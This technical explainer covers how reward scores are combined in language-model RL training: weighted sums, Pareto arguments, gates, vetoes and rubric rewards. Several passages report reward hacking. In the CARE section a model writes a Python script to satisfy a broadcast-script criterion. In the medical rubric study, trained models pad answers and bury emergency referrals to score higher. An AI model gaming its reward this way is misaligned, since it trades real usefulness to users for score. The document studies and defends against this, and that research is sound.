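A developer who worries most about falsehoods can raise the factuality weight, which moves false answers down the ranking. But some preferences don't correspond to any set of weights. Critics of the weighted sum make three main arguments for this, and some prove more than others.

### Relevance can pay for a falsehood

A weighted sum trades factuality against relevance at a fixed rate, so a false answer with enough extra relevance earns a higher reward than a true one. One argument against this is that relevance cannot make up for some errors. Someone who asks for a drug dose and gets a wrong one gains nothing from the answer being relevant.

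Because each score is capped at 1, a high score on one measure can only make up for so much on another, and a developer can choose weights that take advantage of this limit. In the tides example, A (the magnetism answer) earns more than D only if completeness has a larger weight than factuality, and more than B only if relevance has a larger weight than factuality. If the weights add up to one, A also falls below C once the factuality weight passes 0.375. The right weights can therefore put A last among these four answers.

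The argument is much stronger when the other scores have no upper limit. In practice, rewards for separate parts of an answer have no limit, because a longer answer can receive more of them. With the weights used in Fine-Grained RLHF, including a false sentence (−0.5) with two relevant clauses (+0.3 each) raised the reward by 0.1 compared with omitting it, assuming accurate graders and ignoring the other terms.

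### A gain is worth the same at every level

Suppose the three weights are equal and an answer scores 0.1 for factuality and 0.9 for relevance. Raising either score by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the reward, but most readers would value the gain in factuality more, since the answer is already relevant and still almost entirely false. A larger factuality weight would increase the reward for that gain, but it would increase it by the same amount for an answer that already scored 0.9 for factuality. A fixed weight cannot make the value of a gain depend on the starting score. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) use this argument and the one about compensation to justify applying a nonlinear transformation to the scores before adding them.

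The argument doesn't show which gains should count for more. Completeness probably has diminishing returns, because the first few points of an explanation usually matter most. Factuality may have increasing returns over part of its range. Going from one true claim in ten to two leaves an answer useless, while going from nine to ten might let an editor print it unchanged. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give toxic exposure as an example of a curve with both patterns, where harm rises slowly at low doses, then steeply, then levels off.

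A weighted sum trades one reward for another at a constant rate, so training pushes the model towards whichever reward is easiest to raise. If cutting digressions is easier to learn than explaining the tides correctly, the weighted sum will mostly reward cutting, even in answers that hardly digress.

This objection applies to fixed weights on the original scores, not to addition itself. A developer could add the square roots of the scores instead, so that a gain on a low score counts for more than an equal gain on a high one.

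### A compromise that no weights select

Answer C scores 0.7 on every dimension. It is Pareto-optimal among the four answers, meaning that none of the others improves on it in one dimension without being worse in another. A student revising for an exam could reasonably prefer it, but no weighted sum with non-negative weights ranks it first.

To prove this, divide the weights by their total so that they add up to one, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The rewards are then

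$$r(A) = 1 - 0.8\,w_F, \qquad r(B) = 1 - 0.8\,w_R, \qquad r(D) = 1 - 0.8\,w_C, \qquad r(C) = 0.7$$

Each of A, B and D loses 0.8 times the weight of its one bad score. Because the weights add up to one, these three rewards average $1 - 0.8/3$, or 0.733, whatever the individual weights are. At least one of the three rewards must therefore be 0.733 or more, while C's reward is always 0.7.

If C were a slightly better compromise, scoring 0.74 on everything, it would come first only when all three weights lay between 0.325 and 0.35. If a developer gave factuality a weight of 0.4, C would still never come first.

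*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two minerals and three possible mining sites. Two of the sites contain one mineral each. The third contains both but has less to mine, and the owner prefers it because it suits clients with different interests. If its yield is low enough, no pair of mineral prices makes it the most valuable site, so the owner's preference can't come from a weighted sum. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) states the general result that no linear weighting favours a solution in a concave region of the Pareto front, the set of Pareto-optimal solutions. In the tides example, A, B and D lie on a flat surface where the three scores add up to 2.2. C's scores add up to 2.1, so it lies in a concave region behind that surface.

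Other rules can select options in the dent. Tchebycheff scalarization measures how far each score falls short of an ideal value, multiplies the shortfalls by weights, and penalizes the largest. With equal weights and an ideal of 1, the largest shortfall is 0.3 for C and 0.8 for each of the other three, so C wins. According to Roijers and colleagues, every Pareto-optimal policy is best under this rule for some choice of weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends it over the weighted sum partly for this reason.

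### A policy can mix its answers

A good objection to the argument about C is that it compares single answers, while a policy can spread its probability over several. If a policy gives A half the time and B half the time, its average scores lie halfway between theirs. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the same for policies that make a series of decisions. The set of average scores that policies can attain is therefore convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points.

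If the set of attainable average scores is convex, every Pareto-optimal point in it maximizes some weighted sum of the scores. The points that would beat a given Pareto-optimal point on every score also form a convex set. None of them is attainable, so a plane can separate them from the attainable set. The direction perpendicular to this plane gives one weight per score. No weight is negative, because if one were, raising its score far enough would move a better point to the attainable set's side of the plane. With these weights, no attainable point has a higher weighted sum than the Pareto-optimal one.

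Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a broad class of decision problems. They present it as correcting a belief held for more than a decade, and cite Roijers and colleagues among those who held it. But Roijers and colleagues had already explained that mixtures of the policies that weighted sums select are enough whenever randomizing is allowed, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

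For the tides question, a policy that gives A, B and D a third of the time each averages 0.733 on all three dimensions, which is higher than C's 0.7 on each. When such mixtures are allowed, C is no longer Pareto-optimal, and on this view a developer loses nothing if the weighted sum never ranks it first.

A deterministic policy could get the same averages over all questions by writing a false answer to a third of them, a rambling answer to another third, and a fragment to the rest.

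Weighted sums can in principle reach every Pareto-optimal average, but it is hard to choose weights that produce a particular mixture. Lu and colleagues show that almost all weights select a corner of the attainable set, which here means a single answer. Under equal weights, A, B and D tie, so every mixture of the three is optimal, including A alone. Lowering the factuality weight to 0.32 and raising the other two to 0.34 makes A the only best answer. Lu and colleagues solve this by adding a strongly concave term, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability across answers. The KL penalty has the same property, which is why the best policy under equal weights was one specific mixture of the four answers.

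### Value per answer and value on average

The mixture has a higher average than C on every reward, but every answer it gives has a serious fault. A third of its readers are told that magnetism causes the tides, and the answers other people received don't help them. Whether the mixture is better than C depends on whether we should judge each answer separately or the average over many answers.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies training with several rewards, have names for these two cases. If $u$ is the combination rule and $s(y)$ is the list of scores for answer $y$, the two quantities are

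$$\text{expected scalarized return} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(s(y))\,], \qquad \text{scalarized expected return} = u(\mathbb{E}\,[\,s(y)\,])$$

The expected scalarized return applies the rule to each answer and then averages the results, while the scalarized expected return averages each score across answers and then applies the rule. Suppose the rule takes the lowest of the three scores. Always giving C yields 0.7 on both calculations. Giving A, B and D equally often yields an expected scalarized return of 0.2, because each answer's lowest score is 0.2, but a scalarized expected return of 0.733, because all three averages are 0.733.

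Roijers and colleagues show how the order of averaging and applying a rule matters, using a rule that multiplies two scores. One action leads to (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and the other always leads to (1, 1). Leaving out their discount factor, averaging first gives the gamble 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the safe action 1. Multiplying first gives the gamble 0, because one of its scores is always zero. They suggest averaging first when the same person uses the policy many times and the results accumulate, and applying the rule first when each use serves someone else, as with a course of treatment that a patient usually undergoes only once.

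Whether a good average is enough can depend on a person's circumstances. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a commuter with a flexible employer, who can make up for some late arrivals with early ones, and a commuter with a strict employer, who is fined for each late arrival. The first can judge a travel plan by its average arrival time, while the second needs every journey to be on time. The guide also mentions a reservoir policy that is unacceptable despite performing well overall, because it sometimes opens the gates and floods the town below.

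For a weighted sum, the two calculations always give the same result, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,w_F s_F + w_R s_R + w_C s_C\,] = w_F\,\mathbb{E}[s_F] + w_R\,\mathbb{E}[s_R] + w_C\,\mathbb{E}[s_C]$$

A developer who uses a weighted sum can't express a preference between a policy that is always mediocre and one that fails badly in a different way each time, if their averages are equal.

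Mertens and colleagues add a third possibility: applying the rule at every step and adding up the results. For a language model, a step could be a sentence. For example, an answer might contain one true but irrelevant sentence and one false but relevant sentence. A rule that multiplies truth by relevance gives each sentence zero. The same rule gives 0.25 when applied to the whole answer, which is half true and half relevant. A weighted sum would again give the same result either way, provided the answer's scores are simple averages of its sentences' scores.

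Most people who ask a factual question read one answer, so the quality of each answer usually matters more than the average across answers. In those cases, a weighted sum's inability to select C is a real limitation. The average matters more for quantities that add up for one party, such as a company's computing costs for its chatbot. It may also be the right measure for someone who collects thousands of answers to estimate a statistic and can tolerate errors that cancel out.

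For such cases, a developer can use an algorithm like the one in *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025), which applies a nonlinear rule to the average scores. The best policy may then have to randomize, but *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that it never needs to mix more non-random policies than there are scores.

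A nonlinear rule applied to each answer fits easily into the usual training loop, which already maximizes the expected reward of individual answers. Hayes and colleagues explain that such a rule causes problems in tasks with many separately rewarded steps, because standard algorithms assume that the value of future rewards doesn't depend on the rewards already collected. Giving a single reward at the end of the answer avoids this problem.

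### When adding is the right rule

In multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision theory associated with Peter Fishburn, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, values can be added up under uncertainty exactly when a condition called additive independence holds. A lottery is any set of outcomes with probabilities, so a policy is a lottery over answers. Additive independence means that a person's preferences between lotteries depend only on the probabilities of each score taken separately, not on which scores occur together.

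Suppose half of one model's answers are both true and relevant, and the other half are neither. Half of a second model's answers are true but irrelevant, and the other half are relevant but false. Both models are true half the time and relevant half the time, so a weighted sum gives them the same average reward, $(w_F + w_R)/2$, whatever the weights.

A reader would probably prefer the first model. Half of its answers are good, and the bad ones are easy to recognize because they are about something else. The second model never gives a good answer, and half of its answers are falsehoods about what the reader wanted to know. Suppose a true and relevant answer is worth 1 to the reader, an irrelevant answer is worth 0 whether or not it is true, and a relevant falsehood is worth −1. The first model then averages 0.5 per answer and the second −0.5.

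The test also shows where the sum comes from. Let $v(f, r)$ be the value of an answer with factuality $f$ and relevance $r$, and let $f_0$ and $r_0$ be any fixed reference levels. Someone who satisfies additive independence is indifferent between an even chance of $(f, r)$ or $(f_0, r_0)$ and an even chance of $(f, r_0)$ or $(f_0, r)$, because each score has the same probabilities in both lotteries. The two expected values must be equal, which rearranges to

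$$v(f, r) = v(f, r_0) + v(f_0, r) - v(f_0, r_0)$$

The first term on the right depends only on factuality, the second only on relevance, and the third is a constant. The value is therefore a sum of separate parts, but not necessarily a weighted sum, because the first two terms could be nonlinear. For the weights to be fixed, the person must also value a guaranteed score of 0.5 the same as an even chance of 0 or 1, and likewise value every other gamble on a single score the same as its average.

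Additive independence can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose one score is for a correct statement and the other is for a link to a reliable source, and the reader needs only either the statement or the link to find out the truth. The reader would prefer a model that always supplies exactly one to a model that supplies both half the time and neither otherwise. Truth and relevance, by contrast, are each worth more when the other is present, and a weighted sum leaves out this interaction.

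### A weight large enough to act as a veto

Defenders of the weighted sum can reply that extreme weights reproduce some of the rules it supposedly cannot express. Suppose a checker gives an answer 1 if it contains no false claims and 0 otherwise, and relevance and completeness lie between 0 and 1. If the weight on the check, $w_F$, is larger than the combined weights on relevance and completeness, $w_R + w_C$, every answer that passes earns more than every answer that fails, because the worst passing answer earns $w_F$ and the best failing answer earns $w_R + w_C$. In comparisons between passing and failing answers, this has the same effect as a veto, a rule that gives an answer zero reward if it breaks a requirement.

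*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) studies agents that search for evidence before answering. Their reward is the F1 score of the final answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding evidence, and both scores lie between 0 and 1. An answer with an F1 of 1 therefore always outranks one with an F1 of 0, but the bonus can separate answers with similar F1 scores. Before choosing 0.25, the researchers applied several other weights to saved runs and counted how often the bonus reversed the ranking of two runs.

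Such reversals are possible because F1 is not a yes/no score. A bonus of up to 0.25 can outweigh any smaller difference in F1. The same problem arises with a graded factuality score. If relevance and completeness each have a weight of 1, the factuality weight must exceed 40 before a factuality difference of 0.05 always decides the ranking. At that weight, a grading error of 0.05 can also decide it. No finite weight ensures that every factuality difference, however small, decides the ranking. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number, however it is calculated, can represent a strict order of priority between scores. This holds for scores that can take any value in a range. If scores are whole marks out of ten, sufficiently large weights do work.

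In a weighted sum, a failed check is certain to outweigh the other scores only if those scores are bounded. If a developer rewards each relevant clause without limiting the answer's length, enough relevant clauses will outweigh a failed check.

Even when both conditions hold, the weighted sum doesn't fully imitate a veto, because it still rewards failing answers for relevance and completeness, whereas a veto gives them all the same reward. If every answer the model samples for a prompt contains a falsehood, training on the weighted sum makes the most relevant and complete one more likely. The reader who valued a relevant falsehood at −1 would want it to become less likely.

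### Changing the units

Another reply is that a rule can be nonlinear in one unit and linear in another. Multiplying the three scores, for example, is the same as adding their logarithms:

$$\log(s_F \cdot s_R \cdot s_C) = \log s_F + \log s_R + \log s_C$$

The product of the scores is 0.343 for C and 0.2 for each of the others, so an equally weighted sum of their logarithms ranks C first. The proof that no weights select C applies only to the scores in their original units, which are often arbitrary. A developer could, for example, measure factuality as the logarithm of the share of correct claims instead of the share itself.

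Two rewards that rank answers identically can still lead to different policies. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, using the product as the reward would make C about 4.2 times as likely as each of the other answers and give it 58% of the probability. Using the logarithm of the product would make C about 220 times as likely and give it almost 99%. A developer who switches between such rewards therefore has to retune the KL penalty.

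Some preferences can't be expressed as a sum, even after rescaling each score separately. The reader in the lottery example wants a true answer to be relevant but would prefer a false one to be irrelevant, because it would do less harm. In a sum, making an answer more relevant changes the reward by the same amount whether the answer is true or false, so no rescaling can make relevance raise the reward for true answers and lower it for false ones.

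Adding a new score can solve this. Mertens and colleagues describe the general method, which is to calculate the value of the nonlinear rule, treat it as an extra feature, and give it a weight of 1. In the tides example, the extra feature could be 1 if the main explanation is correct and 0 if it isn't. If this feature has a weight of 1, relevance and completeness have weights of 0.5 each, and the original factuality score has a weight of 0, then A earns 1.0, B and D earn 1.6, and C earns 1.7. The linear rule now selects C, but only because the grader applies the threshold before adding the scores. The developer still has to decide what counts as a correct explanation, and the weights no longer describe a trade-off between the original three scores.

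An extra feature of this kind can reproduce any rule for single answers, but not a nonlinear rule for averages. When a policy moves probability from one answer to another, the average of any feature changes linearly, but the lowest of the three average scores does not. This lowest average is 0.2 for a policy that always gives A and 0.2 for one that always gives B, but 0.6 for one that gives each half the time.

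## Gates, vetoes and priority orders

The extra feature that put C first in the tides example came from a threshold, which the grader applied before adding up the scores. Many developers build the threshold into the combination rule itself. The result is a piecewise rule, one whose formula changes when a score crosses a threshold. (The transformation that Maura-Rivero and colleagues proposed is also piecewise, but it acts on one score at a time and ignores the others.)

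A gate is a piecewise rule in which one score determines whether the other scores count. With factuality as the gating score and a threshold of $\tau$, a simple gate is

$$r = w_F\,s_F + \mathbb{1}[s_F \ge \tau]\,(w_R\,s_R + w_C\,s_C)$$

Below the threshold the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 0, so an answer earns nothing for relevance or completeness. A veto is a stricter gate, which sets the whole reward to zero or to a fixed penalty:

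$$r = \mathbb{1}[s_F \ge \tau]\,(w_F\,s_F + w_R\,s_R + w_C\,s_C)$$

A developer can veto on several scores at once by multiplying their indicators. A priority order, or lexicographic order, has no weights at all. It works like the alphabetical order of words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Answer $y$ ranks above $y'$ if

$$s_F(y) > s_F(y'), \quad\text{or}\quad s_F(y) = s_F(y') \text{ and } s_R(y) > s_R(y'),$$

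and completeness settles the order only if the answers tie on both of the other scores.

The table applies these rules to the four answers about the tides, with weights of one third and thresholds of 0.5.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Gate on factuality | Veto on factuality | Veto on every score | Place in priority order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.733 | 0.067 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0 | 2 |
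| C | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 3 |
| D | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0 | 1 |

A minimum of 0.5 on every score leaves only C, the answer that no weighted sum could put first. In a GRPO group of these four answers, the weighted sum gives C an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58 each. This veto gives C +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so the two rules push the policy in exactly opposite directions. The editor who can't print wrong figures would choose a veto on factuality with a threshold of perhaps 0.9, which leaves B and D.

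The priority order never ranks C first, whichever score it compares first, because on each dimension two of the other answers have a perfect score. When factuality comes first, even a tiny difference in it outweighs the other scores. A common compromise is to cap each score at its threshold before comparing, so that all sufficiently factual answers tie on factuality and relevance can separate them. With a cap of 0.5 on every score, C comes first again.

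### Llama 2's switch between two rewards

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models, describes a gate that uses a safety score. The researchers had trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, partly because being helpful conflicts with refusing unsafe requests, and they thought this tension might confuse a single model. They combined the two scores, $R_s$ and $R_h$, as follows:

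$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is flagged, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The flags mark prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. On those prompts, helpfulness has no effect on the reward. On all others, safety has no effect once the safety score reaches 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below this threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it. The rule therefore depends heavily on the flags to deal with the rest.

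Because one score replaces the other, the reward can fall when an answer becomes safer. On an unflagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.14. If its safety score rises to 0.16, the reward drops to 0.05. Adding the second score to the first, as in the gate on factuality above, avoids this.

Before training, the researchers applied the logit function to the combined score, spreading out values near 0 and 1, and then whitened the result (rescaled it to a standard average and spread). They did this for stability and to balance the reward against the KL penalty. Neither step changes how answers rank.

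The threshold of 0.15 would be far too low for the tides question. If the threshold applied to factuality instead of safety, A would pass with its score of 0.2, and its reward would then come entirely from its other scores, which are perfect.

### ALARM: factuality as a bonus for good answers

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALARM*, used an overall quality score as the gate and factuality as the bonus. Their overall score $h$ came from UltraRM-13B, a general reward model, and they expressed it in standard deviations above the average for a set of sampled answers. Leaving out a weight on $h$, the rule is

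$$r = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } h < 0.6 \\ h + \sigma(f) & \text{if } h \ge 0.6 \end{cases}$$

About 30% of the sampled answers scored above 0.6. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the factuality reward $f$ to a number between 0 and 1, so the bonus is always positive, and answers above the threshold always earn more than answers below it.

Lai and colleagues considered relevance, factuality, completeness and length for the bonus. They checked how often each one ranked two answers differently from the overall score, and factuality did so least often. Using factuality as the bonus therefore makes conflict between the rewards less likely, but a developer who adds it because the overall score neglects it might want a bonus that differs from that score more often.

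They tested the rule with the long-form questions, starting model and graders used in Fine-Grained RLHF, the weighted-sum experiment by Wu and colleagues. The results below average three training runs. Factuality is the share of sentences that the factuality model accepted.

| Training reward | Overall score | Factuality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 0.608 | 0.736 | 87.8 |
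| Factuality only | 0.538 | 0.752 | 116.8 |
| Sum of the two | 0.598 | 0.738 | 98.5 |
| ALARM | 0.617 | 0.752 | 97.6 |

ALARM matched factuality-only training on factuality and had the highest overall score. The sum scored between the two single rewards on both measures. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of answers, it preferred ALARM to the sum in 54.0% of the decided cases, but this could be chance, given the spread of 5.9 points across runs. It preferred ALARM to the overall score alone in 59.1% of cases and had no clear preference between ALARM and factuality alone (49.2%).

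These results favour the gate only slightly. It scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the sum on factuality, as measured by the same error-prone model that supplied the training reward. The two methods also differ in more than the threshold, because ALARM passes factuality through a sigmoid while the sum adds it directly.

### Essential criteria and vetoes in rubrics

Gates came into wider use with rubrics. A rubric may contain dozens of criteria, and averaging their scores can let a response make up for failing important criteria by meeting trivial ones.

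Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images, and labelled each criterion either essential or additional. They calculate a weighted sum of all the criteria and multiply it by a mask:

$$m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any essential score is below } 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if two or more essential scores lie between } 0.5 \text{ and } 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

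An essential criterion counts as partly satisfied at a score of exactly 0.5 and fully satisfied only at a score of 1. The rule therefore allows one partial failure but not two. A second mask sets the reward to zero for repetition loops and for mixing languages, much like the penalties for malformed answers in factuality training. If factuality and relevance were the essential criteria in the tides example, A and B would each fail one of them outright and C would only partly satisfy both, so only D would receive any reward.

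Averaged over 15 benchmarks, models trained with the full method on three different datasets scored 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, while those rewarded only for a verified final answer scored 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. The model scored 73.5 before training. But the full method also changed what the graders checked and how, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the mask.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use vetoes to stop reward hacking as it appears. The basic reward is the share of criteria that an answer satisfies. At each training step, a judge model compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the high score seems to come from a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one, marked "Resist", that forbids the trick. The reward becomes

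$$r_{\text{veto}}(y) = r(y)\prod_{k \,\in\, \text{Resist}} s_k(y)$$

where each $s_k$ is 0 or 1. In one case a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the rubric checked only that the answer was a script. The model wrote a Python script. The judge then added a criterion requiring a broadcast script. If this were one of ten criteria and the Python answer satisfied the other nine, it would earn 0.9 from an average and 0 from the veto.

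To test the veto, Li and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with the Resist criteria averaged in like any others. In this test, they switched off the part of the method that adds ordinary quality criteria.

| Training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, average | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Resist criteria, average | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Resist criteria, veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
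| Resist criteria, veto, no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

The veto did better than the average on all three benchmarks, which measure general quality and how well a model follows instructions. In the last row, the vetoes were unreliable because the judge had no reference answer. Human checkers agreed with only 67.1% of its decisions about loopholes, compared with 99.1% when it had one. With so many wrong decisions, the model scored below the fixed rubric on two of the three benchmarks. A mistaken veto does more harm than a mistaken criterion in an average because it removes all of an answer's reward instead of a fraction.

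*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule, also for questions about images. Some of its criteria describe pitfalls, such as a common hallucination, and a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rest of the rubric.

### How a checklist average rewards cheap criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) contains the most detailed test of what happens when meeting some criteria can make up for failing others. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to answer medical questions. They used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. Each question had its own rubric, typically with 20 to 30 criteria. The standard reward was a weighted sum of yes/no verdicts on these criteria, divided by the total positive weight.

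They measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed, question-specific criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. For the 4B model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during training, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

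The researchers blame the weighted sum because it trades criteria off at fixed rates, which favours whatever is easiest to improve. A model can receive as much reward for reminding a parent to keep a child hydrated as for the far harder task of deciding correctly whether the child needs emergency care.

Grouping changes these incentives. Suppose an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets all the criteria in it. If the criteria are statistically independent, the expected reward changes with $p_i$, the probability of meeting criterion $i$, at the rate

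$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

$W_k$ is the total weight of the group, and the product runs over the other criteria in the same group. With twelve equally weighted criteria in three groups of four, each criterion has a rate of 1/12, or 0.083, in a weighted sum. With the product rule, a criterion's rate is 0.243 if the other three in its group each have a 90% chance of holding, and 0.009 if they each have a 30% chance. The reward therefore favours finishing a nearly complete part of the task and gives almost nothing for isolated fragments.

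The researchers also checked the incentives before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescoring them. In their method, ProRubric, a language model rewrites each group of criteria as one short description and adds a failure clause, a condition that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. The table shows how the edits changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

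| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Adding a name raised the weighted sum substantially, while removing the key advice barely changed it. Grouping eliminated the gain from adding names but did not increase the penalty for missing advice, probably because many of the groups had already failed, so removing the advice could not lower their scores further.

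### Changing only how the criteria combine

The main experiment varied how the criteria were combined and kept the criteria and the optimizer fixed. All results below are for the 4B model, and figures for the trained models are averages of three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
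| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that appropriateness had lost, and coverage rose slightly. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing. Changing the weights also recovered almost nothing, even though the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicates, and subtracted points for needless tests. This is good evidence that, at least for these rubrics, the problem was not simply a poor choice of weights.

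The evidence for strict gates is weaker. Partial credit within each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did having the judge give the whole checklist one overall score, which involves no threshold. The researchers don't claim that a strict all-or-nothing rule is better. None of the more successful rewards scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

Part of the fall also came from a gap in the rubric, which had no criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding this criterion to the weighted sum raised appropriateness to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. The same addition raised ProRubric to 43.1, so grouping and the new criterion seem to fix partly different problems.

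None of these models regained the untrained model's appropriateness. ProRubric still adds credit across groups, so its model could gain reward by writing more, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters. A KL penalty limited this growth in length. At $\beta = 0.01$, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the weighted sum with the same penalty scored 27.9 and 27.7.

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both measures and agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where the maximum is 1). Two other judges also scored grouping above the weighted sum, but the judges disagreed on some other questions. In blind comparisons between ProRubric and the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro mostly preferred ProRubric, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80% of the decided cases.

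The effect also varied by subject. Under the weighted sum, a general measure of appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points and ProRubric 7.5. The science criteria required derivations, so a model couldn't satisfy them just by naming things, and easily satisfied criteria were less of a problem to begin with.

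### Gates that pass on doubt

Criteria often depend on one another. Credit for using evidence makes little sense if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, put such dependencies into a graph, with an arrow from each criterion to those that depend on it. Their method, GEAR, then adjusts each criterion's score $p_i$ according to how likely it is that the criteria it depends on hold:

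$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \,\in\, \text{parents}(i)} \bigl(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

A criterion's parents are the criteria it depends on directly, and $\hat q_j$ is a parent's adjusted score. $\lambda$ is the share of credit that remains if the parent certainly fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion applies only if the parent holds. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with the adjusted scores replacing the originals.

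If completeness depends strongly on factuality in the tides example, A's completeness falls from 1 to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2$, or 0.36, and C's falls from 0.7 to 0.532. B and D keep their full scores because their factuality is 1. With equal weights, A now scores 0.52, C scores 0.64, and B and D stay at 0.733. If another criterion depended on completeness, its score would use the reduced value, so low factuality would also lower scores further along the graph. Setting every $\lambda$ to 1 restores the weighted sum, while setting them all to 0, with yes/no verdicts on the parents, gives hard gates.

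Lv and colleagues compared the three options on two models with the same graphs, rubrics and training budget, and averaged the scores across medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Combination rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than no gates. On the medical benchmark, a graph with random arrows also did slightly worse than the weighted sum (55.8 against 56.7), so GEAR's gain seems to come from the content of its graph. Writing the dependencies into the text of the criteria and then adding the scores recovered about half of that gain.

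To see what went wrong with the hard gates, Lv and colleagues measured how much legitimate credit each rule preserved in hand-labelled cases. Hard gates kept 23% of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites were satisfied, while GEAR kept 65%. GEAR let through more undeserved credit than hard gates, but far less than the weighted sum.

In CARE, however, a hard veto beat averaging. One likely reason for the difference is the number of gates. The medical rubrics averaged about eleven criteria and eleven dependencies, so one wrong verdict from the 8-billion-parameter judge could cancel several correct ones. CARE's vetoes covered only specific tricks that the judge had already seen, and a 72-billion-parameter model checked them. Hard gates probably work best when they are few and the checks are reliable.

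### When every answer fails

The policy learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every answer fails a veto, and such groups can be common. Suppose each answer independently has a 5% chance of passing. A group of eight then has a 66% chance ($0.95^8$) of containing no passing answer. A group of 64 has only a 4% chance, but it requires generating and grading eight times as many answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested merging the whole rubric into one all-or-nothing group. In about two thirds of the GRPO groups, every answer then received the same reward. The resulting model still matched ProRubric on appropriateness, but its coverage was 1.5 points lower. Splitting the rubric into several groups of criteria lets an answer earn partial reward, but it also lets success in one group make up for failure in another.

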